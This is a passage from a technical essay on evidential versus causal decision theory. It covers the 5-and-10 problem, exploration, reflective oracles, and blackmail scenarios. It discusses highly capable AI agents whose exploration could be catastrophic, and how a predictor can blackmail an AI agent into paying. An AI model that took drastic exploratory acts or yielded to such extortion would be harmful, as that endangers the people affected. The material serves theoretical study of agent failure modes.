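The two theories are easier to reconcile when the agent has more influence over what happens. In a problem with two acts and two states, where one act is better by the same amount in both states, the theories agree once d is less than that amount divided by the residual spread, ε. In Newcomb's problem, d must fall from 0.98 to below 0.001, which requires nearly perfect self-knowledge. For plans A and B, where A was better by 0.4 and ε was 1, d only has to fall from 0.8 to below 0.4. If the agent has near-total influence, d may not have to fall at all, since the limit can be above 1.

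Huttegger's agent ends up with a credence of zero that it will take one box, so the usual definition of conditional probability leaves P(million|one) undefined. Huttegger defines it by continuity, using the values the agent would have if it still gave that act a tiny positive credence.

### The 5-and-10 problem

When P(a) is zero, so is P(s and a), and the ratio that defines P(s|a) becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined, as Fusco notes in passing in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. This may matter little for people, who are rarely certain what they will do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment. The agent will take exactly one act, and a sufficiently accurate description of the environment gives every other act a probability of zero. EDT cannot evaluate acts with probability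 zero, so such an agent can evaluate fewer of its options as it comes to understand itself better.

The standard illustration is the 5-and-10 problem, which Jessica Taylor describes in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. An agent that follows EDT can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It lives in a deterministic world and knows its own program. Suppose its model of the world implies that it will take the $5.

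1. The agent's credence that it will take the $5 is 1, and its credence that it will take the $10 is 0.
2. Supposing that it takes the $5 changes nothing in its model, so V(five) = 5.
3. To find V(ten), it divides the probability of taking the $10 and getting a given payoff by the probability of taking the $10. This is zero divided by zero for every payoff, so the number it ends up with depends on arbitrary details of the program. Say that it is 0.
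4. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
5. The model's prediction was correct.

Everything the agent predicts will happen does happen. Its low estimate for the $10 bill is wrong, but it never takes that bill, so it never discovers the error. If it had started out certain that it would take the $10 bill, it could have formed an equally baseless low estimate for the $5 bill, and it would have made the right choice by luck.

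The agent can come to expect that it will take the $5 because of how it predicts its own acts. Taylor explains that a fully Bayesian evidential agent has to consider all possible worlds, and these contain a running copy of the agent. To predict what the copy does, the agent must carry out the calculation it is already in the middle of. To avoid this regress, it looks for a prediction that comes true when it acts on it. If acts of probability zero are given arbitrary values, "I take the $10" and "I take the $5" can both be such predictions.

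This failure is unrelated to the conflict in Newcomb's problem. The act completely determines the payoff, so the residual spread is zero, and no predictor or lesion produces a misleading correlation. The earlier bound on the difference between the two scores implies that they should be equal, but it assumes that V(a) exists. An agent with complete control over its payoff can therefore still do badly under EDT, and it could lose much more than $5 if the stakes were higher.

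Taylor points out that the bad belief is very unstable. If the agent gives taking the $10 any positive probability, the division is defined and V(ten) is 10. Exploration and Taylor's proposal, conditional oracles, both use this fact.

CDT avoids the loop in a different way. To evaluate taking the $10, a causal agent imagines an intervention that sets its act to "take the $10" regardless of what its program would have chosen. The imagined world still contains a copy of the program, but the intervention discards the copy's output. The agent can therefore work out the consequences without predicting the program's choice, and U(ten) = 10. This works as long as the program's output affects only the act. If someone else is predicting the agent, the output also affects what they predict, so the agent can't ignore it.

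The causal agent's method has a drawback. A deterministic agent that does something its program doesn't choose is breaking a physical law, and a world where that happens might be strange in other ways. Taylor concludes that both theories have trouble with the problem, but that CDT at least always gives a defined answer. Christiano, who argued for EDT in an earlier essay, says in *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018) that EDT's need to condition on the impossible is an important argument for CDT.

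The strong thesis about deliberation would not solve this problem for EDT. If the agent had no credence about taking the $10, it would never assign that act a credence of zero, but the ratio formula would still have no denominator.

### Taking conditional probability as basic

Perhaps the fault lies in the ratio formula. There are plausible conditional probabilities that it can't supply. Hájek, who has campaigned against the formula for years, argues that the probability of any proposition given itself should be 1, even if the agent has no unconditional credence in it. A continuous dial gives another example. An agent that thinks all settings between 0 and 1 are equally likely has a credence of zero for each of them. It isn't certain that it will avoid any particular setting, and it may know exactly what each would do, but the ratio formula gives none of them a score. (Levi makes room for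 this case by distinguishing options with probability zero from options that the agent has ruled out.)

The alternative is to start with conditional probabilities and define the unconditional ones from them. Karl Popper proposed axioms for this. In one common formulation there are two:

1. For any proposition b, the probabilities given b obey the ordinary rules and give b itself a probability of 1, or else every proposition has probability 1 given b.
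2. P(x and y | b) = P(x | b) · P(y | x and b).

The unconditional probability of x is its probability given something trivially true. If b is trivially true, x is the act a and y is the state s, the second axiom becomes

P(a and s) = P(a) · P(s|a)

When P(a) is positive, dividing both sides by it gives the old ratio formula. When P(a) is zero, P(s|a) can still have a value, and so can V(a). Hájek prefers this reading of EDT, and Rabinowicz suggests a similar weakening, in which the ratio formula must hold only for acts with positive probability.

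In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent can now be certain that it would get $10 if it took the $10 bill, even if its credence in taking that bill is zero. V(ten) is then 10, so it takes the $10. Since the agent knows its own program, it can no longer expect to take the $5, so the bad prediction is no longer self-fulfilling.

Unfortunately, the axioms also allow the agent to be certain that it would get nothing. When P(a) is zero, the equation above becomes 0 = 0 × P(s|a), which is true for any value of P(s|a). Popper's axioms require the credences given a to be consistent with one another, but they don't connect them to the agent's beliefs about the actual world. An agent could be certain that $10 bills are harmless and also certain that, if it took this one, the bill would turn out to be attached to a bomb. V(ten), which was undefined under the old definition, now has a value, but that value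 may be absurd.

Another proposal keeps the division but makes the divisor an infinitesimal, a number greater than zero and smaller than every ordinary positive number. If the agent's credence that it will take the $10 bill is an infinitesimal ι, and its credence that it will take the bill and get $10 is 0.9ι, the ratio is 0.9. This has some appeal for those who think that nothing possible should have a probability of exactly zero. Hájek lists many philosophers who have held some version of that view, though he doesn't hold it himself.

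In 1994 Vann McGee showed that the sets of conditional probabilities that satisfy Popper's axioms are exactly those that can be obtained by dividing infinitesimal-valued probabilities and rounding the results to the nearest ordinary number. So infinitesimals don't make the values any more sensible. The agent could just as well have a credence of 0.1ι that it will take the bill and get $10, and the ratio would then be 0.1.

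Near-total influence gives some protection against bad values of V(a). If V(a) is defined, it differs from U(a) by at most ε, however peculiar the agent's credences given a. This protection requires ε to be small across every state, including states with a credence of zero. If the influence is only typical, the credence η of the exceptional states could be exactly zero and the agent could still be certain of one of them given a, as with the bomb. The protection also requires sensible values of m(a,s). These are expectations given a and s, and an evidential agent that is certain it won't do a has no firmer basis for them than for P(s|a).

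Sensible values have to come from somewhere else. The agent can't get them directly from experience if it has never done anything like act a. It could copy them from a causal model, but this invites Vassend's objection that the two theories would then no longer differ.

Even Popper's axioms may not provide a usable score for an agent that can prove what its program will do. If the program's output is a matter of logic and the program does not take the $10, then "the program takes the $10" is a contradiction, and every proposition has probability 1 given a contradiction. Conditional on taking the $10, the agent would be certain both that it gets $10 and that it gets nothing, so it could not calculate an expected utility. To evaluate taking the $10, it would have to treat as possible something it can prove false.

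## Repairing the evidential score by exploration or by limits

An agent can keep all its acts possible by sometimes choosing at random, which computer scientists call exploration. Suppose that with a small probability δ it ignores its scores and tosses a coin between its two acts, and that otherwise it takes the act with the higher score. Its credence in each act is then at least δ/2, however much it works out about its own program, so V(a) always exists.

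In the 5-and-10 problem, an exploring agent takes the $10 bill unless the coin makes it take the $5 bill. If δ is 1%, that happens once in 200 choices on average and costs the agent an average of 2.5 cents per choice.

This is an unusual reason to explore, as Abram Demski notes in *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*. Agents normally explore to learn what their acts do, but this agent already knows and explores only to keep its evidential scores defined. A causal agent doesn't need to explore for this reason, because U(a) is defined whether or not it does.

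The two purposes require very different amounts of exploration. Any positive δ, even 10⁻³⁰, is enough to define V, because one tiny number can still be divided by another. But an agent that has to learn from experience must actually try each act, probably more than once.

### The Scary Door problem

Trying every action can be disastrous, as Demski's Scary Door problem shows. An agent thinks there is some chance that doors of a certain shade of red hide monsters that will destroy the universe if anyone disturbs them. It can get little evidence either way from outside. If the doors are safe, it would sometimes have good reasons to open one.

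If the agent explores at a fixed rate, it will eventually open a red door. At a rate of one in a thousand, the chance that it has opened at least one is 63% after a thousand doors and over 99.99% after ten thousand. If it never opens one, it may miss something valuable and never find out.

Most agents can explore at tolerable risk because their worst available act does limited harm. An agent with near-total influence may be able to destroy everything it cares about. If its worst act would kill eight billion people, taking that act with a probability of one in a million each day means 8,000 expected deaths a day.

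In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a general result of this kind. Their agents receive a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and can't rule out any environment that a computer could simulate. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected reward approaches the best it could still achieve from its current position. This is a weak requirement, because an agent that has fallen into a trap can meet it by doing as well as is still possible there. Even so, the theorem implies that an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or permanently lose every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and his co-authors call the second fate incapacitation, because an agent in the real world could hardly lose those opportunities without losing most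 of its other abilities.

The main step is to show that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it gives up on something after n attempts. Some computable environment matches all its experience so far, but in that environment one more attempt would bring the maximum reward for ever. The agent would fall short there permanently, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. Now suppose that one of the things it keeps trying has at least a 1% chance of destroying it each time. Its chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. (The proof assumes that the real environment doesn't offer near-maximal rewards for ever, since an agent that had found them could stop exploring.)

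An agent that simply maximises expected reward can avoid this fate by no longer exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe act always yields 1/2. A risky act either yields 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or always yields 0. The agent initially considers these two possibilities equally likely, and it discounts future rewards by 10% per step. Trying the risky act once at the start gives the agent an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 if it never tries. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, its credence that the act will never yield a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt then has an expected value below 0.46, so the agent never tries again, even if the act would have started to yield 1 at step 101.

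An agent can also let someone else explore. The same paper describes an agent called Mentee that sometimes hands control to a mentor, who might be a human, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. This makes learning safer if the mentor is trustworthy, but it gives an evidential agent no score for acts that the mentor would never take, which for a sensible mentor presumably include opening red doors.

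### Acting against a proof

An agent that reasons by proof can also keep its options open without randomness. If it finds a proof that it will take some action, it takes a different one. This is called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". According to a comment on *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, the rule is occasionally useful because it stops the system that generates the proofs from settling the agent's decision too early. If the agent's axioms are true, it never has to apply the rule. For example, it will never find a proof that it leaves the $10 bill, because finding one would make it take the bill and so make the proof's conclusion false.

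A discussion below *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* considers whether the rule is enough. One difficulty is that an agent might prove something absurd about what follows from an act without having any short proof that it won't do the act. The rule also can't be extended to agents with exact knowledge of their own probabilities. If such an agent takes the $10 exactly when its probability of doing so is zero, no probability is consistent with its behaviour. The rule works for an agent that relies on proofs because it can't find proofs of some truths about its own behaviour.

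In a probabilistic version, the agent avoids any act it is almost certain it will take. This can be dangerous, because an agent that became almost certain it would leave a red door shut would have to open it.

### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

Any positive δ defines V, so a natural approach is to let δ shrink to zero and keep the limiting scores. Taylor's decision theory with conditional oracles, COEDT, does roughly this. It must also handle the circularity in the agent's predictions of itself.

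In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions ordinary programs cannot. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) wanted an oracle that could answer questions about programs that use the oracle themselves. Their motivating example is Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players are programs, and each predicts the other by running it, neither finishes.

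A reflective oracle takes a program and a number p, and answers whether the program returns 1 with probability greater than p. It always answers yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

This last provision prevents paradoxes. A program could ask the oracle whether it will itself return 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A fixed answer of yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 half the time, and the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half.

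Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can be right about all such programs at once. They also show that causal agents who use it to choose their acts play a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time. No ordinary computer could run a reflective oracle, though *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that some are limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its guess at each answer until it settles on the right one. The same paper says the assumption that all the players share one oracle is hard to justify.

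An evidential agent needs to compare conditional probabilities, so Taylor's version of the oracle answers questions that compare them. In Taylor's version of the 5-and-10 problem, taking the $10 counts as winning (a utility of 1) and taking the $5 as losing (a utility of 0). The agent asks whether it is more likely to win given that it takes the $10 than given that it takes the $5. It takes the $10 if the answer is yes and the $5 if it is no.

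### Taking the limit

Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes to the agent's question. The agent takes the $10 with the same probability. If q is zero, one of the probabilities in the question is undefined, so the oracle can keep answering no.

To exclude this case, Taylor looks at nearby values of q. If q is strictly between 0 and 1, even as small as 0.001, the agent sometimes takes each bill, so both conditional probabilities exist. The agent is certain to win given that it takes the $10 and certain to lose given that it takes the $5, so the right answer is yes. This remains true as q approaches zero, so Taylor requires the answer to be yes at zero too. An oracle that always answers no therefore fails the test. Only q = 1 passes, so the agent always takes the $10.

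The general definition covers any finite set of programs that always halt and return 0 or 1. They can ask only finitely many questions, so an oracle can be represented as a complete list of yes-or-no answers. A distribution gives each possible list a probability. One list comes up at random, and every program uses it. The distribution is *fully mixed* if every list has a positive probability. Three steps then define which distributions are acceptable:

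1. For a fully mixed distribution Q, a distribution R gives correct answers about Q if its answers are right about what the programs do when their lists come from Q.
2. For any other Q, take a sequence of fully mixed distributions that approaches Q, and a distribution with correct answers about each of them. If those distributions of answers approach some R, then Q leads to R. Averages of such R's count as well.
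3. Q is *reflective* if it leads to itself.

The answers in a reflective distribution are accurate about that distribution. They are also a limit of answers that were accurate about slightly different distributions in which every act had a nonzero probability.

Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that some distribution always meets this condition. The theorem concerns a closed, bounded region that is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose a rule assigns to each point in the region a non-empty, convex set of points in the region. Suppose also that the rule's graph is closed, meaning that if a sequence of points approaches x, and a sequence of points from their assigned sets approaches y, then y belongs to the set assigned to x. Then at least one point belongs to its own assigned set.

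Distributions over a finite number of lists form a region of this kind, and the rule assigns to each Q all the distributions it leads to. Taylor then has to check the three conditions on the rule:

- *The sets are non-empty.* Mix Q with a fully mixed distribution, in ever smaller amounts, and choose correct answers about each mixture. These answers all lie in a bounded region, so some subsequence of them converges, and Q leads to its limit.
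- *The sets are convex.* Step 2 includes averages for exactly this purpose.
- *The graph is closed.* Taking limits in step 2 closes it, and Taylor shows that it stays closed when the averages come in.

A point that belongs to its own assigned set is a distribution that leads to itself, so a reflective distribution exists. The argument about q shows that the agent takes the $10 under every reflective distribution, not just one chosen to give the right result.

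Taylor compares this to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium in game theory. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if they both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. But if each player has a tiny probability of choosing A by mistake (a "tremble"), choosing A is better for both, so only the equilibrium in which both choose A survives. In both the game and COEDT, the bad equilibrium depends on something having a probability of exactly zero. The tremble breaks a tie between two defined scores in the game, while in COEDT it supplies a missing score.

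COEDT avoids the harm of exploration because the mistakes occur only in the nearby distributions, and the agent itself never takes the $5. It can also score the act of opening a red door without ever opening it. But that score is only as good as the agent's beliefs about monsters, and taking a limit can't improve those beliefs. Sound reasoning about a situation the agent already understands is enough for it to choose the $10 bill, but not to decide about the red door, because that choice depends on a fact the agent can't learn by thinking.

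### What can still go wrong

The limit guarantees that V(a) exists but not that it is sensible. Taylor handles choices among three acts by splitting the agent into two parts. The first part either takes the first act or passes control to the second part, which chooses between the other two. In a comment on the essay, Taylor gives an example where this fails. The first part can stop and get 0, or pass control to the second, which can choose between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. The best plan is to pass and then choose 1, but passing and then always choosing 1/2 is a stable equilibrium.

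Suppose that in the nearby distributions the second part has a tiny probability t of being set to choose 1, and that in 90% of those cases the first part stops. Conditional on choosing 1, the agent then expects only 0.1, because the first part will probably stop before the second part can choose. Conditional on choosing 1/2, it expects nearly 1/2. The right answer to its question is therefore to choose 1/2, however small t is, and also in the limit. Taylor calls this an irrational threat that matters despite having a probability of zero, and regards it as a serious problem for sequential choices. An oracle that could choose between more than two answers at once might avoid it.

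As in the 5-and-10 problem, the failure needs no opponent, so great power is no protection against it.

Other agents can cause similar trouble. In the limit, an act the agent never takes is associated with worlds that have almost no probability, and COEDT places almost no restrictions on what others do in those worlds. Suppose the operator of a dam never opens its gates. Her score for opening them might be calculated as if everyone downstream would respond by setting fire to their own homes. Ideally, a rule would ensure that nobody takes an act that is worse than every alternative in all possible worlds, even when we suppose that somebody has done something unexpected. COEDT doesn't supply such a rule. One may be harder to find when the agents' interests conflict, because some of them might take such acts to extort others.

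Games between COEDT agents usually have many equilibria. Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, but they can both cooperate in equilibrium if the nearby distributions correlate their mistakes. For example, suppose both cooperate with probability close to 1, both defect with probability 0.001, and each mixed outcome has probability one in a million. Then V(cooperate) is almost exactly 3 and V(defect) is about 1.004, so both cooperate. If they are instead close to certain to defect and make their mistakes independently, V(defect) is about 1 and V(cooperate) is about 0, so both defect. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the theory doesn't determine which one the players reach.

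The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had also used limits to complete a related definition. According to *Dependency equilibria* (2024), he introduced dependency equilibria in 2003 to make sense of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In such an equilibrium, each player maximises expected payoff conditional on their own act. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) explains that the limits are needed because the denominators in these conditional payoffs may be zero. Spohn's definition includes every Nash equilibrium in games with two players and two acts each, but a slightly stricter definition, which treats the zero-denominator cases differently, does not.

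*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) proves a permissive condition for such equilibria. A combination of strategies is a dependency equilibrium if the others can punish each player in a way that would leave that player no better off than the combination does, whatever that player did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defection holds the other player to at most 1, so any combination that gives both players at least 1 qualifies. For example, the first player can always cooperate while the second defects half the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 4. Nobody has to carry out the punishment, which appears only in the limit, as the first part's decision to stop did in the three-act example.

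*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies learners that predict themselves along with their environment. If these learners share a random signal, their equilibria include Spohn's.

### The argument that the two theories agree

Once V(a) is defined for every act, one can ask again whether it differs from U(a). Demski argued for some years that it should not, on the grounds that the act doesn't shift the agent's credences in the states at all. Near-total influence narrows the gap by making the residual spread, ε, small, whereas Demski's argument, if it works, removes the gap for agents with any amount of influence.

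The argument represents the decision problem as a network of variables joined by arrows. A causal agent treats its act as an intervention, which cuts the arrows leading into the act, while an evidential agent uses only the probabilities. The results can differ only if something the agent hasn't observed, such as a lesion, influences the act.

Next, suppose the agent chooses a *mixed strategy*, which is a probability for each act, and a random draw then picks the act. In its later form, the argument makes four assumptions:

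1. The causal structure and the probabilities are compatible, so that both theories are working on the same problem.
2. Every act has a positive probability through exploration, or else the scores of impossible acts come from limits.
3. The agent knows its own mixed strategy when it evaluates its acts.
4. Nothing influences the act except the mixed strategy.

The third and fourth assumptions imply that the agent already knows everything that influences its act except the random draw. The draw is not evidence about a lesion or a past prediction, so doing a changes the agent's credences only about the effects of a. U(a) also takes those effects into account, so the two scores are equal.

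Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem knows that it will take both boxes with probability 0.99 and one box with probability 0.01. The predictor knows these probabilities too but can't foresee the draw. A draw that selects one box is therefore no evidence that the million is there, so both theories prefer taking both boxes. *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* presents the proof as a version of the tickle defence in which knowledge of one's strategy replaces knowledge of one's cravings. If the agent knows its strategy only approximately, its act can be at most weak evidence about other things.

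The third assumption is demanding, though COEDT makes it more plausible by showing that an agent's predictions of itself can be consistent. Demski thought the fourth was the weakest. One objection to it involves two copies of a deterministic agent, far apart and with the same information. Their acts are perfectly correlated, but neither can cause the other, so something else must influence both. Demski replied that the CDT he had in mind uses a logical notion of causation, on which an agent should think of itself as controlling a perfect copy's act as well as its own. This reply saves the argument, but only for a version of CDT that most causal theorists don't defend. Lewis would have counted the copy's act as part of the state, which the agent can't affect.

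Abram Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, also argued from learning. Suppose an agent plays Matching Pennies against someone who sees its choice first, so it always gets 0. A causal agent may think each time that the other choice would have given it 1, and end up expecting 1/2 from either. It would then turn down a guaranteed 1/4 to keep playing, and go on losing. Demski proposed that an agent's causal expectations shouldn't be open to systematic correction in this way. For acts that the agent keeps taking, this requirement pushes U towards V. But a simpler explanation of the example is that the agent has the wrong causal model, since an ordinary causal theorist would agree that its choice influences an opponent who can see it.

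As Demski acknowledged, experience can't correct expectations about acts that the agent never takes, so the two theories could still choose different acts. His example was XOR Blackmail. A blackmailer who can predict the agent sends a letter demanding money only if either a disaster has struck or the agent will pay, but not both. Once the letter has arrived, paying is a sign that no disaster has struck, though it can't prevent one, so an evidential agent pays and a causal agent refuses. One could define CDT as a limit of agents that sometimes make mistakes, as with trembling hands, but Demski conceded that he had no independent reason to require this.

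XOR Blackmail also made him less confident in the original theorem. If an agent who receives such letters chooses at random whether to pay, and the blackmailer predicts even these random choices, disaster will have struck every time the agent refuses and never when it pays. These experiments suggest that paying prevents disasters, yet it seems clear that it doesn't. In a note added to the essay, Demski concedes that this intuitive idea of causation may come from something other than wishful thinking.

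In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski gave up the view. He had noticed that all his arguments seemed to need every act to have a positive probability, and he found a case where exploration can't ensure this. A predictor runs a perfect simulation of an agent facing two glass boxes, one with $100 and one with $1,000. If the simulated agent takes only the $1,000, the real agent also sees two full boxes. Otherwise the real agent finds the $1,000 box empty. If an agent sees two full boxes and is certain that it is the real agent, it must also be certain that it will take only the $1,000, since otherwise that box would be empty. Its credence in taking both is zero, even if it explores, because the simulation includes the exploration.

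The natural solution is for the agent to allow that it may be the simulated one, in which case a full box doesn't prove anything about what it will do. But in the original argument's network, whatever the agent observes is certain, so the agent can't have this doubt. Demski concluded that the agreement between CDT and EDT came partly from his way of representing decisions. He suggested another that would bring both theories close to updateless decision theory, which chooses the policy that looked best before the agent observed anything. He has since noted that he no longer endorses that direction either, although he stands by most of his specific observations.

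## When a rare act carries misleading evidence

An act's evidential score can be defined and still be a very bad guide. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a poor act and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had damaged its hardware. Rays occasionally strike, so the best act has a positive probability and its V is defined. But when the agent supposes that it takes that act, it must also suppose that it is damaged and would pay a good deal to be reset, so the act gets a low score.

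Yudkowsky and Soares give a numerical example. An agent can take $1 or $100. With a tiny probability, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and if she learns this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a check-up. Suppose she expects to take the $1. Then she would take the $100 only because of a ray, so V(hundred) is $100 − $1,000 = −$900, while V(one) is almost exactly $1. She therefore takes the $1. Experience won't correct her, because whenever a ray makes her take the $100, she does lose $900. U(hundred) is nearly $100, since almost certainly no ray has hit her.

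Exploration at any positive rate was enough in the 5-and-10 problem, but here it has to be common compared with the rays. If she takes the $100 through exploration once in a million choices and because of a ray once in a billion, only about one in a thousand of the times she takes it involves a ray, and V(hundred) is $99. She would take the $100 even if exploration were only ten times as common as the rays. But letting the exploration rate shrink to zero, as COEDT does, brings the problem back, because exploration eventually becomes rarer than the rays.

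An evidentialist can ask why the agent expected to take the $1 in the first place. If she starts out thinking she is equally likely to take either bill, a ray is equally likely whichever she takes, so V(hundred) is nearly $100 and she takes the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an evidential agent is "at the mercy of her priors", whereas a causal agent takes the $100 whatever she expects. That is true, but nothing about the choice would lead a sensible agent to expect to take the $1.

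The worry is more realistic for an act that has always been a bad idea until today. Suppose a plant's emergency valve has only ever opened because its controller malfunctioned. If the controller relies on that record, opening the valve looks like a sign of a malfunction even today, when it is the right thing to do. The evidentialist will reply that the controller should also consider today's readings, since a healthy controller would open the valve on a day like this. But the controller can be confident of that only if it already expects to open the valve on such a day, which is what it is trying to decide.

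### How far a rare state can move the score

The choice between the bills is an example of typical near-total influence. Each bill has one definite payoff unless a ray strikes, which is very rare. The bound for uniform influence is of little use here, but a second bound accounts for how rare the exceptional states are.

Let all utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let B be the set of exceptional states, with total credence η, and let ε now be the most that the utility of act a can vary across the other states. The credence in "B and a" can't exceed the credence in B, so

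P(B|a) = P(B and a) / P(a) ≤ η / P(a)

Both scores average over the ordinary states and the exceptional ones. The averages over the ordinary states alone differ by at most ε. The exceptional states have a weight of η in U(a) and P(B|a) in V(a). If the ordinary states are worth about w, the exceptional ones can pull one score down by at most w times their weight, and push the other up by at most 1 − w times theirs. Together these effects come to no more than the larger of the two weights, and neither weight exceeds η/P(a). Hence

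|V(a) − U(a)| ≤ ε + η / P(a)

Suppose B is a fault with a credence of one in a million and ε is zero. If P(a) is 0.01, the probability of the fault given the act is at most 0.0001, and the scores differ by no more than that. If P(a) is also one in a million, the limit rises to 1 and no longer constrains the difference between the scores, which can be almost that large. For example, suppose the act is worth 1 to a healthy agent and 0 to a faulty one, and that the fault always produces the act and nothing else does. Then V(a) is 0 and U(a) is 0.999999.

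A rare act is evidence of a fault only to the extent that the act is more likely with the fault than without it. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose any of a million plans, and the fault would also make it choose at random. Its credence in each plan is one in a million, yet no plan is evidence of the fault. If the fault makes an act a hundred times more likely, a one-in-a-million fault still has a probability of only about one in ten thousand given the act. The dangerous acts are those that hardly anything but the fault would produce. An agent with great power may have some drastic options of this kind, which it has never had a good reason to use.

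### Evidential Blackmail

Somebody else can also arrange for an act to carry misleading evidence. Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail problem concerns an AI agent that has grown rich on the stock market. It has the same structure as the XOR Blackmail case that troubled Demski. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost the agent $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher also has the agent's source code and can predict perfectly whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message.

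The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. In the message, the researcher explains all this and asks for the money.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays | Message, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that refuses | No message, loses nothing | Message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

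An evidential agent choosing between these two policies in advance would choose to refuse. Once the message has arrived, though, paying is a sign that there is no scandal, so V is −$100 million for paying and −$150 million for refusing, and the agent pays.

A causal agent refuses to pay, since paying leaves it $100 million worse off whether or not there was a scandal. But Soares and Fallenstein also describe a second blackmailer, who succeeds against a causal agent. This blackmailer can plant a virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million. Once the virus is planted, paying prevents the larger loss, so a causal agent pays. The blackmailer plants the virus because he foresees this.

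The scandal is the rare exceptional state. The agent's credence in it is 0.4% beforehand, but after reading the message, the agent is certain of a scandal on the supposition that it refuses to pay. The researcher can demand any sum smaller than the loss from the scandal. An agent that could limit that loss to $1 million would never pay more than that, so uniform near-total influence protects against this kind of blackmail, while typical influence doesn't because it allows for an unlikely disaster that the agent can't contain.

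An evidentialist can point out that, with these figures, the evidential agent pays only if the researcher's predictions are right more than about 99.8% of the time. Suppose they are right 99% of the time. An agent that refuses then gets a correctly aimed message in 0.396% of all cases (99% of the 0.4% with a scandal) and a mistaken one in 0.996% (1% of the rest). Given the message and a refusal, the probability of a scandal is therefore only 28% and the expected loss is $43 million, so the evidential agent keeps its money. Smaller demands need much less accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmailer asks for $1,000 when the disaster is a termite infestation costing $1,000,000. If the infestation also had a 0.4% chance, a predictor who was right 54% of the time could collect.

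### Managing the news

Lewis's charge that EDT manages the news fits this case well, because the blackmailed agent spends $100 million on a sign that there is no scandal. In a passage that *Egan and Agents* quotes, Lewis calls managing the news "the ostrich's useless policy". The ostrich avoids bad news, which does nothing to prevent the bad event. In *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow describes the complaint as being that EDT favours acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would.

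The charge has to be stated carefully, because an evidential agent doesn't want false comfort. It wouldn't take a pill that made it believe there was no scandal, since a scandal is no less likely given that it takes the pill. The agent that pays the researcher isn't deceived either, because there is no scandal whenever it pays.

*Egan and Agents* offers a test for whether EDT is misleading in a given case. The test is to suppose that a fact the act doesn't influence, such as whether there was a scandal, is settled one way, and then the other. If there was a scandal, the agent is wrong to imagine that paying comes with no scandal. If there wasn't, it is wrong to imagine that refusing comes with one. So even before finding out whether there was a scandal, the agent knows that its comparison assumes a difference between the two options that doesn't exist.

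The paper's remedy is to keep the evidential formula but, for this one decision, give the fact the same credence under every act. By default, this is the average of its original credences conditional on each act. In the blackmail case, that makes a scandal 50% likely either way, so paying has an expected cost of $175 million and refusing $75 million. The average is hard to defend when the fact is a rare fault. In the choice between the $1 and the $100, a ray would also get a credence of about one half. This does no harm to that choice, but an agent who reasoned the same way about insurance against rays could pay hundreds of dollars to cover something that almost never happens.

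An evidentialist can also reject the test because it treats facts outside the agent's influence as fixed when comparing acts, and the two theories disagree about whether to do this. *Egan and Agents* admits that the argument borrows something from CDT but defends this on epistemic grounds.

### Knowing one's own motives

A better-known defence is Eells's extension of the tickle defence, which relies on the agent's knowledge of its own motives. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) states it in terms of probabilities. Let A be the act of smoking, S the illness, C a gene that causes both, and T a complete description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Philosophers call T a "metatickle", after an imaginary agent who feels a tickle in his little finger exactly when the million is in the box.

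1. The gene can affect the act only through the agent's beliefs and desires, so once these are given it makes no further difference: P(A|T and C) = P(A|T and not C).
2. The agent knows T, so P(T) = 1, and therefore P(A|C) = P(A|not C).
3. If C is no evidence about A, then A is no evidence about C: P(C|A) = P(C|not A).
4. The act was evidence about the illness only by way of the gene, so P(S|A and T) = P(S|T).

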